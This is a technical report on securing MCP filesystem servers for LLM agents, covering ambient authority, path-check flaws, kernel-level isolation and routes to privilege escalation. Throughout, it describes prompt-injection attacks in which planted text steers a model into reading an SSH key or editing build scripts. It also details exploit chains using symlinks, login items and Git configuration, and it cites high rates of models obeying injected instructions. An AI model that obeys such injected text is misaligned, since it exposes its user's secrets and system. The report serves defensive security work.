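# Sandboxing the filesystem server of an LLM agent

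## The filesystem server and the authority it runs with

A filesystem server is a program that reads, writes and lists files on behalf of a large language model (LLM), which only produces text. Another program, the agent application, sends the model a task and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a tool request, the application passes it to the program that carries it out, then sends the result back to the model and repeats the process. Together, the model and these programs form an LLM agent. Coding assistants are the most familiar example.

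Agent applications commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted standard of its kind. In MCP's documents, the "host" is the agent application and the "client" is the component inside it that talks to one server. This report uses "host" in its older sense of the machine and its operating system, outside any container or virtual machine.

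A user normally configures a filesystem server with one or more allowed directories. The server's own code tests each requested path against that list, in what this report calls the path check. The operating system does not have the list, so it lets the server open anything the server's account may open, which is usually far more than the allowed directories. A sandbox restricts this access with limits that the server's own code does not enforce and cannot lift.

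### One request, from the model to the disk and back

Suppose a user, Ana, has a Linux laptop on which her account has the user id 1000. She wants an agent to help with the project in /home/ana/project, and she has configured that folder as the only allowed directory. The private SSH key she uses to log in to other machines is in /home/ana/.ssh. One text file in the project came with material she downloaded and never read. It contains a sentence, written by an attacker, that instructs any model that might process the file to fetch the key.

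A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system. An ordinary process can access the disk only by making a system call, a request such as "open this file", which the kernel grants or refuses. Every process has a user id, a number that the kernel checks against the file's owner and permissions. User id 0 belongs to root, the administrator, for whom the kernel skips most of these checks.

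Ana asks for a summary of the project. The agent application sends her request to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a structured request that names a file-reading tool and gives a path. The application may show this to Ana for approval, and then sends it to the server as a short message. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives an example message that contains the method (tools/call), the tool's name, the arguments, and metadata with the client application's name and version. The message has no field for the origin of an argument, so a path that Ana typed looks the same as one the model took from a stranger's text file.

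The server unpacks the message, runs its path check and makes the system call. The kernel opens the file because the server process runs with user id 1000 and user 1000 may read the file. The server puts the contents into a response, and the agent application appends them to the model's context, the text the model receives as input for its next step. Bühler and colleagues describe the same loop with a filesystem server that reads source code and writes documentation. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer or the application stops it, for instance after a timeout.

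The context now contains the attacker's sentence alongside Ana's request. If the model follows that sentence, this is prompt injection, an attack in which material supplied as data contains instructions and the model acts on them. The next tool request may then contain the path of the SSH key. The kernel will again allow the read, because the server runs as user 1000 and user 1000 may read the file. The path check in the server's code is the only step that treats the key differently from the project's files, unless the application also asks Ana to approve the request and she notices the path.

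### Local launch and inherited rights

The server runs as user 1000 because it inherits Ana's user id. The Model Context Protocol specification has the client launch a local server as a subprocess and exchange messages with it over standard input and output. On Linux, a new process runs with the user id of the process that started it unless something changes it. Ana starts the agent application from her desktop, the application starts the server, and both run as Ana. The server therefore has her account's access to /home/ana/.ssh, even though nobody explicitly granted it.

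Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends connecting to local servers through standard input and output because only the client can then reach the server, whereas other programs on the machine may be able to call a server that listens on a network port. This protects the channel into the server but doesn't limit what the server can access. The same guidance says that clients offering one-click setup SHOULD warn users that servers run with the client's privileges, and SHOULD launch servers in a sandbox with minimal default rights. In a specification, SHOULD marks a recommendation and MUST marks a requirement. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) uses MUST for the rule that a message cannot contain a line break. A client can therefore follow every binding rule of the transport and still give the server access to Ana's whole home directory. Bühler and colleagues report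 that many local servers do run with the agent's privileges and no isolation.

An operator can limit what the server can access by running it in a namespace, a container or a virtual machine. A Linux namespace gives a process its own view of one kind of resource. For example, a directory that exists on the host can be missing from the process's file tree. A container applies several namespaces and other restrictions to a group of processes, which still share the host's kernel. A virtual machine provides more isolation by running a separate kernel on simulated hardware.

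### What an approval covers

Many agent applications ask the user to approve each tool call. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what this approval controls in local servers launched over standard input and output. It determines whether the application sends the call with the arguments shown, but it doesn't restrict which paths the server process can open. When Ana approves reading one project file, the server still runs as user id 1000 and can open the SSH key, just as it could before she approved the call.

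The study puts the gap into a definition. Let t be a tool and d its deployment, meaning the server version, its launch configuration, the intended workspace and the initial state of the files. Reach(t) is the set of all file reads and writes that the tool performs under any argument an attacker can steer. B(t; d) is the set that the tool's published description and the deployment justify. The tool "launders" filesystem capability when

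Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d),

that is, when at least one reachable effect lies outside the justified set. For Ana's server, B contains reads and writes under /home/ana/project. If the path check is missing or faulty, Reach contains the key as well. An approval prompt filters single calls out of Reach, one at a time and only as well as the person reading it; the set itself does not shrink.

Huang, Tang and colleagues found that two tools in Anthropic's own server for Git, the version-control system, could together expose a file from outside the repository. The tool that stages files for the next commit accepted the file, and the tool that displays staged changes then returned its contents. A user who approved both calls would have seen two routine Git operations, one with an odd path.

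Approval still gives some protection. If the prompt shows the path of the SSH key and Ana reads it, she can refuse. This only helps if the server does what the displayed call describes and Ana keeps reading the prompts after she has seen dozens of them.

### Ambient authority, least privilege and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is the set of rights a process holds because of who started it, whatever request it is serving. The server names a file without presenting Ana's permission to read that particular file, and the kernel checks the name against everything that user 1000 may do.

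The opposing principle, least privilege, is that every program should get only the privileges its job requires. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder included it among the eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their passage on it, reprinted in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason they give is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. The principle therefore applies to an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake as much as to one that an attacker has misled.

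Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should start with no access and add permissions. A locally launched server instead starts with all of Ana's access and relies on its own code to limit it.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this failure its name and illustrates it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there collected usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

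Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fall short. Making the compiler refuse file names in other directories would block users who had good reasons to write there. Making it refuse the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and could not state which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

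Ana's server is a deputy in the same position as Hardy's compiler, except that it holds exactly its user's rights, while the compiler held a right that its user lacked. If Ana alone chose the paths, there would be no confusion. But the model sits between Ana and the server, and through it a person with no account on the laptop can choose a path, which the kernel then checks as if Ana had chosen it.

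Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. The compiler would have received one capability for the statistics file and, from the user, another for the output file, and could not have opened any file by name alone. (In Linux, "capability" instead means a separately grantable part of root's power.) Mainstream operating systems still open files by name under ambient authority, so the practical course is to keep that mechanism and reduce the server's authority by running it with an account, a file tree or a set of kernel rules that prevents it from opening the key.

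### Where servers check who is calling

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, examined whether MCP servers check who sent a request. They analyzed 6,137 server projects, 2,421 in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. Their analysis tool follows each server tool from the call that triggers it to the sensitive operation at the end, such as a file access or a command, and tests whether any authorization check on that route applies to the present call. Where the code leaves this unclear, the analysis tool runs the server and observes whether the operation succeeds.

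In 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, authorization was missing, or the server performed it once and reused the result for later callers. The share was 52% among developer tools, by far the largest category. The overall figure should be treated with some caution because the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 3,160 insecure entries out of 5,714, or about 55%. "Around half" is a fair reading. The same team separately examined 87 popular projects and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

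The team's more useful finding for Ana is that authorization checks are scattered across tool handlers, dispatch code and helper functions. MCP has no common layer that enforces authorization, so each developer writes the checks into the server. Any system behind the server receives only the server's identity. For a filesystem server, that system is the kernel, and the identity it receives is user id 1000.

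The attacker in this study is a remote program that sends calls to a server that a legitimate user has already authorized. Ana's server has no network address, and only her agent application holds the other end of its input channel. The tests called local servers like hers through a proxy, so strangers presumably can't reach some of the insecure ones until somebody exposes them. Better caller checks wouldn't protect Ana's key either, because the call that requests it comes from the right caller.

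### The steered, the compromised and the malicious server

How much a given control is worth depends on how much of the server the attacker holds.

With a **steered server**, the server's code is intact, but the attacker controls text that ends up in the model's context and through it influences the arguments of tool calls. Huang, Tang and colleagues assume this kind of attacker. Their tests begin at the tool call, so they measure what a server does with a bad argument, but not how often a model would produce one. The attacker can use only the operations that the server offers, and each request has to pass the path check. If the check wrongly allows a request, the result is scope escape, which means access to files outside the allowed directories using rights the server already had. Once the key has been read into the context, the attacker still needs a way to get it off the machine.

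A **compromised server** is a legitimate server whose process now runs an attacker's code, for instance because of a flaw in the server or in a library it loads. The attacker controls every system call the process makes. The attacker's code can skip the path check and request the file directly from the kernel, and no approval prompt appears because no tool call takes place. Only the kernel's limits on the process still apply, and for a server launched in the ordinary way those are the limits of Ana's account.

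In the third case the server was **malicious from the start**, and the attacker wrote the program that Ana installed. Its code runs at launch, before the model has requested anything. Sometimes the attacker also writes the launch command. According to a Model Context Protocol proposal on client security, one-click installation can execute embedded commands that the user never reviews. The attacker also writes the tool descriptions, which enter the model's context and can contain instructions to the model, a technique called tool poisoning. Bühler and colleagues reproduce code from a supposed Google Maps server whose descriptions look harmless, but one function builds a different network address from character codes and sends its requests there.

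In both a compromised server and a malicious one, the attacker's code runs with the rights of the process, but the two cases differ in who can impose the sandbox. An honest server can give up rights as it starts, and if the kernel makes that step irreversible, the limits still apply to an attacker's code that gets in later. A malicious server will skip that step, so the agent application, or whatever else launches the server, has to set the limits before any of the server's code runs.

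## Path checks inside the server

In Ana's setup, only the path check separates her SSH key from her project files. The check depends on details of file naming that are easy to get wrong. Even the reference filesystem server that the MCP project publishes as an example for other developers mishandled two of them until July 2025. Many people install that server unmodified. The package index ecosyste.ms counted about 1.8 million downloads in one month in early 2026, although automated installs inflate such figures.

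### From a requested path to an open file

The reference server is a Node.js program. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, hosts a copy of its main source file from early 2026. At launch, the server reads the allowed directories from its command line, converts each one to an absolute path, follows any symbolic links in it and stores the result. A symbolic link is a small file containing another path, which the kernel follows when a program opens the link.

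Each request then goes through a function named validatePath. Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, reported both flaws, and Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, prints the function as it stood before the patch. It works in this order:

1. **Expand.** A leading tilde becomes the home directory, and a relative path becomes an absolute one.
2. **Normalise.** The function removes detours, so /home/ana/project/../.ssh becomes /home/ana/.ssh.
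3. **Compare.** If the result lies in none of the allowed directories, the function refuses the request.
4. **Resolve links.** The function obtains the real path, with every symbolic link followed, and compares that path with the list too.
5. **Act.** The function returns a path, and the tool that called it performs the file operation.

The function has to normalise a path before comparing it, because the unnormalised path in step 2 begins with Ana's project folder and would pass. The comparison in step 4 catches paths that look harmless but contain a link leading outside the folder. A file the server is about to create has no real path yet, so the function resolves and tests the parent folder instead.

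The early 2026 copy has fourteen tools. Thirteen take a path, and each of these calls validatePath before its main file operation. The other tool reports which directories are currently allowed.

### Roots

That list can come from Ana's agent application instead of her command line. Through an MCP feature called roots, the application can send a server a list of relevant directories. In Glama's copy, the server requests these roots after connecting, and if the application returns at least one valid directory, the new list replaces the old one. Suppose Ana has configured /home/ana/project, but her agent application has her whole home directory open and declares it as a root. The allowed directory is now /home/ana, so the path check can let the SSH key through even when it works as designed.

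A declared root doesn't restrict a server that ignores it. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes roots as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". It says servers SHOULD respect the boundaries, but the protocol cannot enforce this. The application sends the roots to the server in a message that never reaches the kernel.

The Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated roots. According to the project's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, few clients supported roots, few servers relied on them, and they were less useful because they were optional for servers. Roots still work for now. The earliest revision that can remove them is the first one released on or after 28 July 2027, according to the project's register of deprecated features.

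According to the specification, developers should instead pass directories through tool parameters, resource addresses or server configuration. Server configuration is a safer boundary than tool parameters. The model writes the tool parameters, so text an attacker has placed in the context can influence them. Ana writes the server configuration, and the model can't change it through a tool call unless the file is in a directory the server is allowed to write to.

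### The prefix flaw, CVE-2025-53110

Beber reported both flaws to Anthropic on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July. The security blogger behind Embrace The Red had found the path validation problem independently.

The old comparison tested whether the requested path began with the same characters as an allowed directory. Ana's allowed directory is /home/ana/project. If she also has a folder named /home/ana/project-clients, its path passes that test, so the server would have accepted requests to list, read and change the files in it. The flaw exposes any neighbouring folder whose name starts with the allowed folder's name, and people often create such folders by adding "-old" or "-backup" to a name. It did not expose the SSH key, because /home/ana/.ssh does not begin with /home/ana/project.

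A correct test requires the match to end where a folder name ends. For a normalised path p and a normalised allowed directory d:

p lies in d if and only if p = d, or p begins with d followed by "/".

The path /home/ana/project/notes.txt passes, but /home/ana/project-clients fails because "project" is followed by a hyphen instead of a slash. Code that implements this rule needs a special case when the allowed directory d is "/", because adding a slash would produce "//" and reject everything. Miggo, a security company that analysed the patch, reports that the patch replaced the old test with a dedicated function that checks whether a path lies within the allowed directories.

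In Beber's test, Anthropic's model Claude used the flaw to access a folder, and the server returned the folder's contents. Claude then looked up the list of allowed directories again, noticed that the folder wasn't on it, and remarked that this might be a security vulnerability.

### The link flaw, CVE-2025-53109

This much further-reaching flaw came from error handling. Resolving the real path of a file that doesn't exist produces an error in Node.js. The old function caught that error and tested the parent folder, which is reasonable for a new file. But when the function found a forbidden link, it raised an error inside the same block of code, and the same handler caught it.

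Suppose Ana's project contains a link named notes.txt that points to her SSH key. The path /home/ana/project/notes.txt passes the first comparison. The function then resolves the link, finds the target outside the project and raises an error to refuse the request. The handler treats this error as a sign that the file is missing. It checks the folder that contains the link, /home/ana/project, finds it allowed and returns the link's own path as valid. The tool opens that path, and the kernel follows the link to the key.

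The symbolic link has to exist already, because none of the fourteen tools creates one. In Beber's demonstration, a less privileged account on the same Mac created the link, and the agent of a more privileged user then read a system file through it. Ana's downloads could also supply the link, since archives and Git repositories can contain them. The same download could include the sentence telling the model to open the link. Beber also wrote through links and used this to run code on the machine.

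The remedy is to test the parent folder only when the error is "does not exist" and to end the request on any other error. A separate server written in Go, which Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server* reproduces in part, does this.

A link can still cause a write outside the project if it points to an outside file that doesn't exist yet. Resolving the link gives "does not exist", the link's parent folder passes the check, and a plain write would then create the outside file. The reference server's writing code, shown in Glama's *Write File*, prevents this by first trying to create the file in exclusive mode, which fails if anything already has that name, including a link whose target doesn't exist. If that attempt fails, the code writes to a temporary file with a random name and renames it over the old entry, which replaces the link without touching its target.

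### Affected versions, scores and later advisories

Sources differ on which versions are vulnerable. GitHub's advisories, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) and *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), list versions before 0.6.3 and, in the package's date-based numbering, before 2025.7.1. The public vulnerability records in GCVE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) give 0.6.4 instead of 0.6.3, which makes version 0.6.3 itself vulnerable. All four list 2025.7.1 as fixed, so it is the oldest version worth running.

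The severity scores differ more. The advisories and the public records give both flaws 7.3 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For the link flaw, Beber's announcement, which Intruder quotes, gives 8.4, and Tenable's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 9.1 under version 3.1. The official 7.3 is hard to use for comparing the flaws because it rests on identical ratings for both, even though the link flaw exposed every file that the server's account could open and the other exposed a few neighbouring folders.

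In April 2026, ecosyste.ms listed only these two advisories for the package, and Snyk, another vulnerability database, reported no known security issues. That is mildly reassuring, but it only covers problems that someone had found and reported.

### Between the check and the use

Even with a correct comparison and error handler, the server is still vulnerable because it checks a path and opens it in separate steps. Programmers call this flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

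Suppose the server checks /home/ana/project/report.txt and finds an ordinary file in the project. Before the server opens it, another process replaces report.txt with a symbolic link to the SSH key. The server then opens the path it approved, and the kernel follows the link to the key. The other process can also replace a folder along the path with a link.

An attacker who can only influence the arguments of tool calls would struggle to exploit this race, because the attack requires a second process that can change the project folder at the right moment. A build script that Ana runs under her own account could do it, but it can already read the key directly. The race matters when the second process has fewer rights than the server. That process may run under another user's account with write access to a shared folder, or it may be a command-line tool that Ana has confined to a container with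 only her project inside. If she leaves the filesystem server unconfined, code in the container may be able to use the server to reach files outside the container.

According to comments in its code, the reference server writes to a temporary file and then renames it to guard against this race. The rename protects the last part of the path, but the kernel still looks up the preceding folders by name. Reads are less protected. In Glama's copy, the image and audio tool passes the approved path to an ordinary open operation, which follows any link present at that point.

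The official Python toolkit has the same gap. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documents a helper that rejects any path resolving outside a given folder, and its recommended example then opens the returned path by name. This blocks paths that use `..` to leave the folder and symbolic links that already exist, but not a link created between the check and the open.

### Opening files relative to a directory handle

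Linux can resolve a path, enforce the boundary and open the file in one operation. The server first opens /home/ana/project once, at launch, and keeps the resulting handle. A handle is a number that refers to an open file or directory, and it keeps referring to that object even if somebody changes the names around it. For each request the server then calls openat2, a system call that Linux has had since version 5.6, in 2020:

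```
how.flags   = O_RDONLY
how.resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH
file = openat2(project_handle, "report.txt", how)
```

(The real call also takes the size of the "how" structure.) With RESOLVE_BENEATH, the kernel keeps every step of the path lookup inside the directory the handle refers to. It rejects absolute paths, any ".." that would climb out of the project, and any link that leads outside. If another process swaps in a link to the key before the call, the kernel finds the link during its own lookup and rejects the path. A swap after the call has no effect on the server, which already holds a handle to the right file. If the kernel can't rule out that a simultaneous rename let a ".." lead outside the directory, the call returns an error and the server can try again.

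The server must then read from the handle and not look the file up by name again. Creating a folder or renaming a file takes one more step, because the system calls for these operations don't accept RESOLVE_BENEATH. The server first opens the parent folder with openat2, then performs the operation relative to that folder's handle, using a single name with no slashes.

RESOLVE_BENEATH rejects absolute links even when their targets lie inside the project, so some harmless projects will produce errors. The openat2 call exists only on Linux, while people also run the reference server on macOS and Windows. The standard file functions of Node.js don't offer it, so the reference server would need a component written in another language.

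An older flag, O_NOFOLLOW, rejects a symbolic link only when it is the last part of a path. If /home/ana/project/data is a link to /home/ana/.ssh, the flag allows a request for a file in data, because the link is in the middle of the path and the file at the end is an ordinary one.

Neither option stops hard links. A hard link is a second name for the same file. If Ana's key had a hard link in her project folder, the kernel would treat it as an ordinary file, because the path would contain no symbolic link and would stay inside the folder. Hard links are harder to create than symbolic links because both names must be on the same filesystem, and most Linux distributions stop an account from linking to another user's file unless it can already read and write that file. A process that can create a hard link to Ana's key could therefore usually have read the key directly.

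After opening a file, the server can check its hard link count and refuse it if the count is above one, but this would also block files that some package managers hard-link to save disk space.

When a file in the project is hard-linked to one outside, the reference server's use of rename happens to protect the outside file from writes. The rename puts a new file under the name inside the project and leaves the outside file unchanged. According to the readme of a community variant on Glama, the July 2026 release of the reference server still works this way. The variant writes into the existing file instead, to preserve its metadata and to suit programs that depend on the file staying the same object. If the file were hard-linked, such a write would also change the outside file.

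### What a check in the server's own process can bound

These repairs all concern a server whose code is intact. People often argue that a path check can restrict a steered server but not a compromised one, because the check runs inside the process it restricts.

The reference server checks paths inside its own process, where validatePath is an ordinary function that the tools call, but other designs needn't. A small separate program could check the paths, open the files and pass only the open handles to the server, which would run under an account with no access to Ana's home directory. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, and it would also limit what a compromised server could do. The kernel would provide the protection by keeping the two processes apart.

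A path check can limit what a steered server does only if the check is correct, every file operation passes through it, and the attacker can't change the list of allowed directories, which a client's roots can replace. In Glama's copy, the tool that lists files with their sizes checks the folder, then looks up the size of each entry without another check. That lookup follows links. If the project contained a link to Ana's SSH key, the listing would show the size of the key file, though not its contents. This leak hardly matters, but it shows that somebody has to review the tools one by one.

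The claim about a compromised server holds for any check that exists only in the server's code, because the attacker's code can skip it. openat2 doesn't change this, because the server has to pass RESOLVE_BENEATH with each call and the attacker's code can leave it out. The claim doesn't extend to kernel rules that a process can impose on itself but not remove, such as Landlock rules.

Path checks are worth having. Zealynx, a security company, comes close to dismissing them when it calls path validation in application code bypassable, citing decades of vulnerability reports, the kernel's control over links, and races. The reports do show that developers often get these checks wrong. But the comparison with the added slash closes the prefix flaw completely, and openat2 has the kernel handle both links and races. Zealynx's objection still holds if the server is compromised.

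Whoever wrote the sentence in Ana's text file has no code running on her laptop and depends on the server to fetch the key, so a correct check is enough to stop this attacker from getting it. The check also stops a model that picks the wrong folder by mistake. It can enforce rules that are awkward to express as limits on a whole process, such as letting one tool read a file that another tool may not change, or refusing access to a password file inside the project. When it refuses a request, it can return an error that lists the directories the model may use.

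Ana should keep the check, but she shouldn't rely on it alone to protect her key. If the only part of her home directory visible to the server's process were /home/ana/project, the old code would still have approved the link to her key, but the kernel would have found no file at the link's target.

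## How file access becomes higher privilege

So far the attacker has tried to read Ana's SSH key. Her filesystem server can also write files, which can do more damage because other programs on her laptop run certain files or follow the settings in them. An attacker who can influence such a file can use the other program's privileges as well as the server's.

### Four outcomes

Writers on filesystem servers use phrases like "sandbox escape" and "system takeover" for several different outcomes. Beber's summary of the 2025 flaws goes from reading files to "root-level compromise" within a few lines. The table below separates four outcomes.

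| Outcome | What the attacker gains | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Scope escape | Access to files outside the allowed directories, with rights the server already had | The path check is missing or wrong, and the server's account may open the file |
| Code execution as the same user | Commands that run as Ana | A program running as Ana trusts a file the attacker influenced, or the server has a flaw that lets code in |
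| Privilege escalation | Rights that the server's account lacked, up to those of root | A more privileged program trusts such a file, or that program or the kernel has a flaw |
| Container escape | Host resources that the container should withhold | A program on the host trusts a file that the container can write, or the kernel or container software has a flaw or an unsafe setting |

If the server reads Ana's SSH key, that is scope escape and nothing more, because no attacker's code runs.

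An attacker can execute code without escaping the server's scope. Suppose the model follows the attacker's sentence and adds a line to a build script in /home/ana/project. The path check correctly allows this write. When Ana next builds the project, the line runs as user 1000 and can read the key without going through the server.

Root inside a container or virtual machine does not give control of the host. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic desktop product that runs commands in a virtual machine on the user's Windows computer, normally under a new low-privilege account for each command. Researchers at Armadin got it to run commands as root, left the inner sandbox for the rest of the virtual machine, and removed the limits on which internet domains it could contact. But they first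 needed to run code on the Windows host, so the attack went from the host into the virtual machine, and Anthropic doesn't consider it a security issue for that reason. Removing the network limits still matters because an attacker could then send data out.

An attacker can also escape a container without becoming root. Suppose Ana runs the filesystem server in a container that can access only her project, but builds the project on the host. If the attacker uses the server to alter the build script, the script runs on the host as Ana the next time she builds. This requires no flaw in the kernel or the container software.

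*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, puts privilege escalation and the confused deputy in a single entry. The two often differ, because a confused deputy often gives the attacker only rights that the deputy already has, as Ana's server does.

### The argument from a write to another program's rights

Most of these outcomes can come about in the same way. The argument has three premises:

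1. **Influence.** The attacker influences what the server writes to a file.
2. **Write access.** The kernel lets the server's process write to that file.
3. **Trust.** Another program later runs the file, or follows the settings in it, without checking who wrote them. That program can do something the attacker couldn't do through the server.

The attacker's instructions therefore take effect with the other program's rights. If that program runs as Ana, the result is code execution as Ana. If it runs as root and the server doesn't, the result is privilege escalation. If it runs on the host while the server runs in a container, the result is a container escape.

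The same argument fits in one line. Let I be the set of files whose contents the attacker can influence, W the set of files the server's process may write, and T(p) the set of files that program p trusts. The attacker can make use of p when

I ∩ W ∩ T(p) ≠ ∅,

that is, when at least one file belongs to all three sets. With a steered server, a correct path check keeps I inside the allowed directories. With a compromised server, the attacker's code makes its own system calls, so I includes everything in W, and only the kernel's limits and the behaviour of other programs still help.

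The step fails if any one premise is missing. If Ana's server has no tools for writing, a model that follows the attacker's sentence cannot change the build script. If the target is the system-wide list of scheduled jobs, which root runs, the kernel refuses user 1000's write because the file belongs to root, even if the model requests the write and the path check fails. If the server writes the attacker's text into notes.txt, the text has no effect unless a program treats that file as instructions.

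An attacker can also gain higher privilege without going through a trusted file. If they can run code in the server, they can try to exploit a kernel flaw directly. If they can read a password or key, they can use it to get into other accounts without writing to any file.

### How often models follow injected instructions

The evidence for the influence premise is strong, at least for models without added defences. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers, including a filesystem server and a local Git server, with 122 tools in total. The team used an LLM to generate 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones, then reworded each malicious request to include a plausible reason for the harmful step.

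The team then ran each ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious requests as injections, which gave 500 attack cases for each model in each of two modes. In the mode called ReAct, the model chooses its next tool after seeing the last result. In plan-and-execute mode, it writes a complete plan before it starts. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|
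| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The overall average is 84.8%. Planning first helped three of the models, presumably because an injected step stands out against an existing plan, but it didn't help DeepSeek-V3. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are weak evidence for that, and in ReAct mode Qwen3-Max did slightly worse than GPT-5.

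The differences between kinds of attack matter more for Ana. Tampering with the user's workspace, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks, had the highest success rate in five of the eight combinations of model and mode. The models were more likely to ask for confirmation when a request would plainly destroy something. A one-line change to a build script probably looks more like a harmless request than a destructive one.

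Every test placed a carefully written injection in front of the model, the team tested no defences, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are not the odds of a successful attack on Ana. The team also didn't report separate results for the filesystem server. The attacks used rights the agent already had, so a high rate shows that the model will make the call, but not that a trusting program exists at the other end. Still, at these rates Ana shouldn't count on the model to refuse.

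### Files that other programs trust

**Login and scheduled-job entries** list programs that the operating system starts when a user logs in or at set times. An entry in Ana's home directory starts a program as Ana. The system-wide equivalents can start programs as root, but normally only root can write to them. A filesystem server that runs as root removes this protection.

**Shell profiles** are files of commands that run whenever Ana opens a terminal. They are stored in her home directory and run with her rights, but an altered profile can lead to root access. If Ana runs administrator commands in the same terminal and types her password there, the profile may already have changed what those commands do. This route requires no software flaw, but it works only if Ana has administrator rights and uses them.

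**Repository hooks and build scripts** are inside the project. A hook is a script that Git runs at certain moments, such as just before a commit. On Linux and macOS, Git ignores hooks that lack execute permission. Build and test tools also read configuration files that can name commands to run. When Ana uploads her commits, Git sends build scripts but not hooks. An automated build service may then run these scripts under its own account, possibly with credentials for publishing the software.

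**The agent application's server list** contains the command that starts each local server. On Ana's laptop, these commands run as Ana. The list is often in the home directory, but some coding assistants also read one from the project folder.

Ana can protect the files outside her project by denying the server write access to them. That doesn't work for build scripts, because the agent's task may require editing them. She has to address the trust premise instead, by reviewing changes before she runs the build or by running the build in a sandbox too.

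### The macOS login item

Beber, who found the link flaw, used it to write a login entry on a Mac. The server followed a link in an allowed folder and wrote the entry into the user's own login items folder. When the user next logged in, macOS read the entry and opened the Calculator app, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program.

All three premises held in the test. The attacker typed the requests to Claude directly, so the test doesn't show that a hidden sentence in a file would have been enough. The server ran as the logged-in user, who can write to that folder, and macOS starts the programs named in the folder's entries.

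The attack escaped the server's permitted scope and then ran code as the logged-in user. In Beber's scenario, a less privileged local account planted the link, so that account gains privilege by running code as another user. But the code has no more rights than the server's account. It gets root rights only if the server itself runs as root, as Beber later acknowledges, although the summary describes unprivileged users who "fully compromise the system".

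Beber also lists scheduled jobs, the settings that control which libraries programs load, and the system libraries as possible targets. On a normally configured machine, user 1000 can't write to the system-wide versions of any of these. Ana could also have stopped the demonstration by running the server under an account with no access to her login items, even with the link flaw in place.

### A Git server next to a filesystem server

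In this case two servers together gave an attacker something that neither offered alone. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in January, describes three flaws in the Git server:

- **CVE-2025-68143.** According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the tool for creating repositories accepted any directory that the server process could access. The developers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25.
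- **CVE-2025-68144.** Two tools passed their arguments to Git unchecked, so Git could interpret an argument as an option that overwrites a file. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) gives 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, and The Hacker News gives 2025.12.18.
- **CVE-2025-68145.** The server had a setting that was supposed to limit it to one repository, but it never compared requested paths with that setting. Version 2025.12.18 fixed this.

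Cyata recommends version 2025.12.18 or later, which fixes all three flaws. On their own, the flaws let an attacker delete files or read them into the model's context. For instance, an attacker could turn the folder with Ana's SSH key into a repository and have the Git server display its contents.

To run code, the researchers also needed a tool that writes files, such as the filesystem server or a code editor's own writing feature. They first considered hooks. These failed because neither the filesystem server nor the editors set execute permission on the files they wrote. But a repository's configuration can also name a command for Git to run when it stages certain files, and this works without execute permission on any file. The Git server created a repository, the filesystem server wrote the configuration, and the Git server then staged a file and ran the command. (The Hacker News names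 repository creation as the trigger, but Cyata's own account has it at staging.)

This attack could work even if the filesystem server's path check were perfect, because the repository could be in an allowed directory. What the attacker gains depends on where Git runs. If Ana confines the filesystem server to a container but runs the Git server normally, the command runs outside the container under her user account.

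The update doesn't remove this possibility for an existing repository. If /home/ana/project is already a Git repository, its configuration file is in the allowed directory. By the mechanism Cyata describes, a changed configuration could take effect when Ana, her editor or a fully patched Git server next stages a file. Ana should therefore deny the filesystem server write access to the project's .git folder, since an agent that edits source code rarely needs this access. She would also have to prevent the server from renaming or replacing the folder.

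Cyata's first report, in June 2025, covered the unchecked repository paths and the leak of files into the context. Anthropic classed it as merely informative, but reopened the case in July after a second report that included code execution, and accepted it in September. Someone reviewing the Git server by itself could easily have made the same initial judgment, and Cyata's advice to audit which servers run together addresses this problem.

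### The dispute over launch commands

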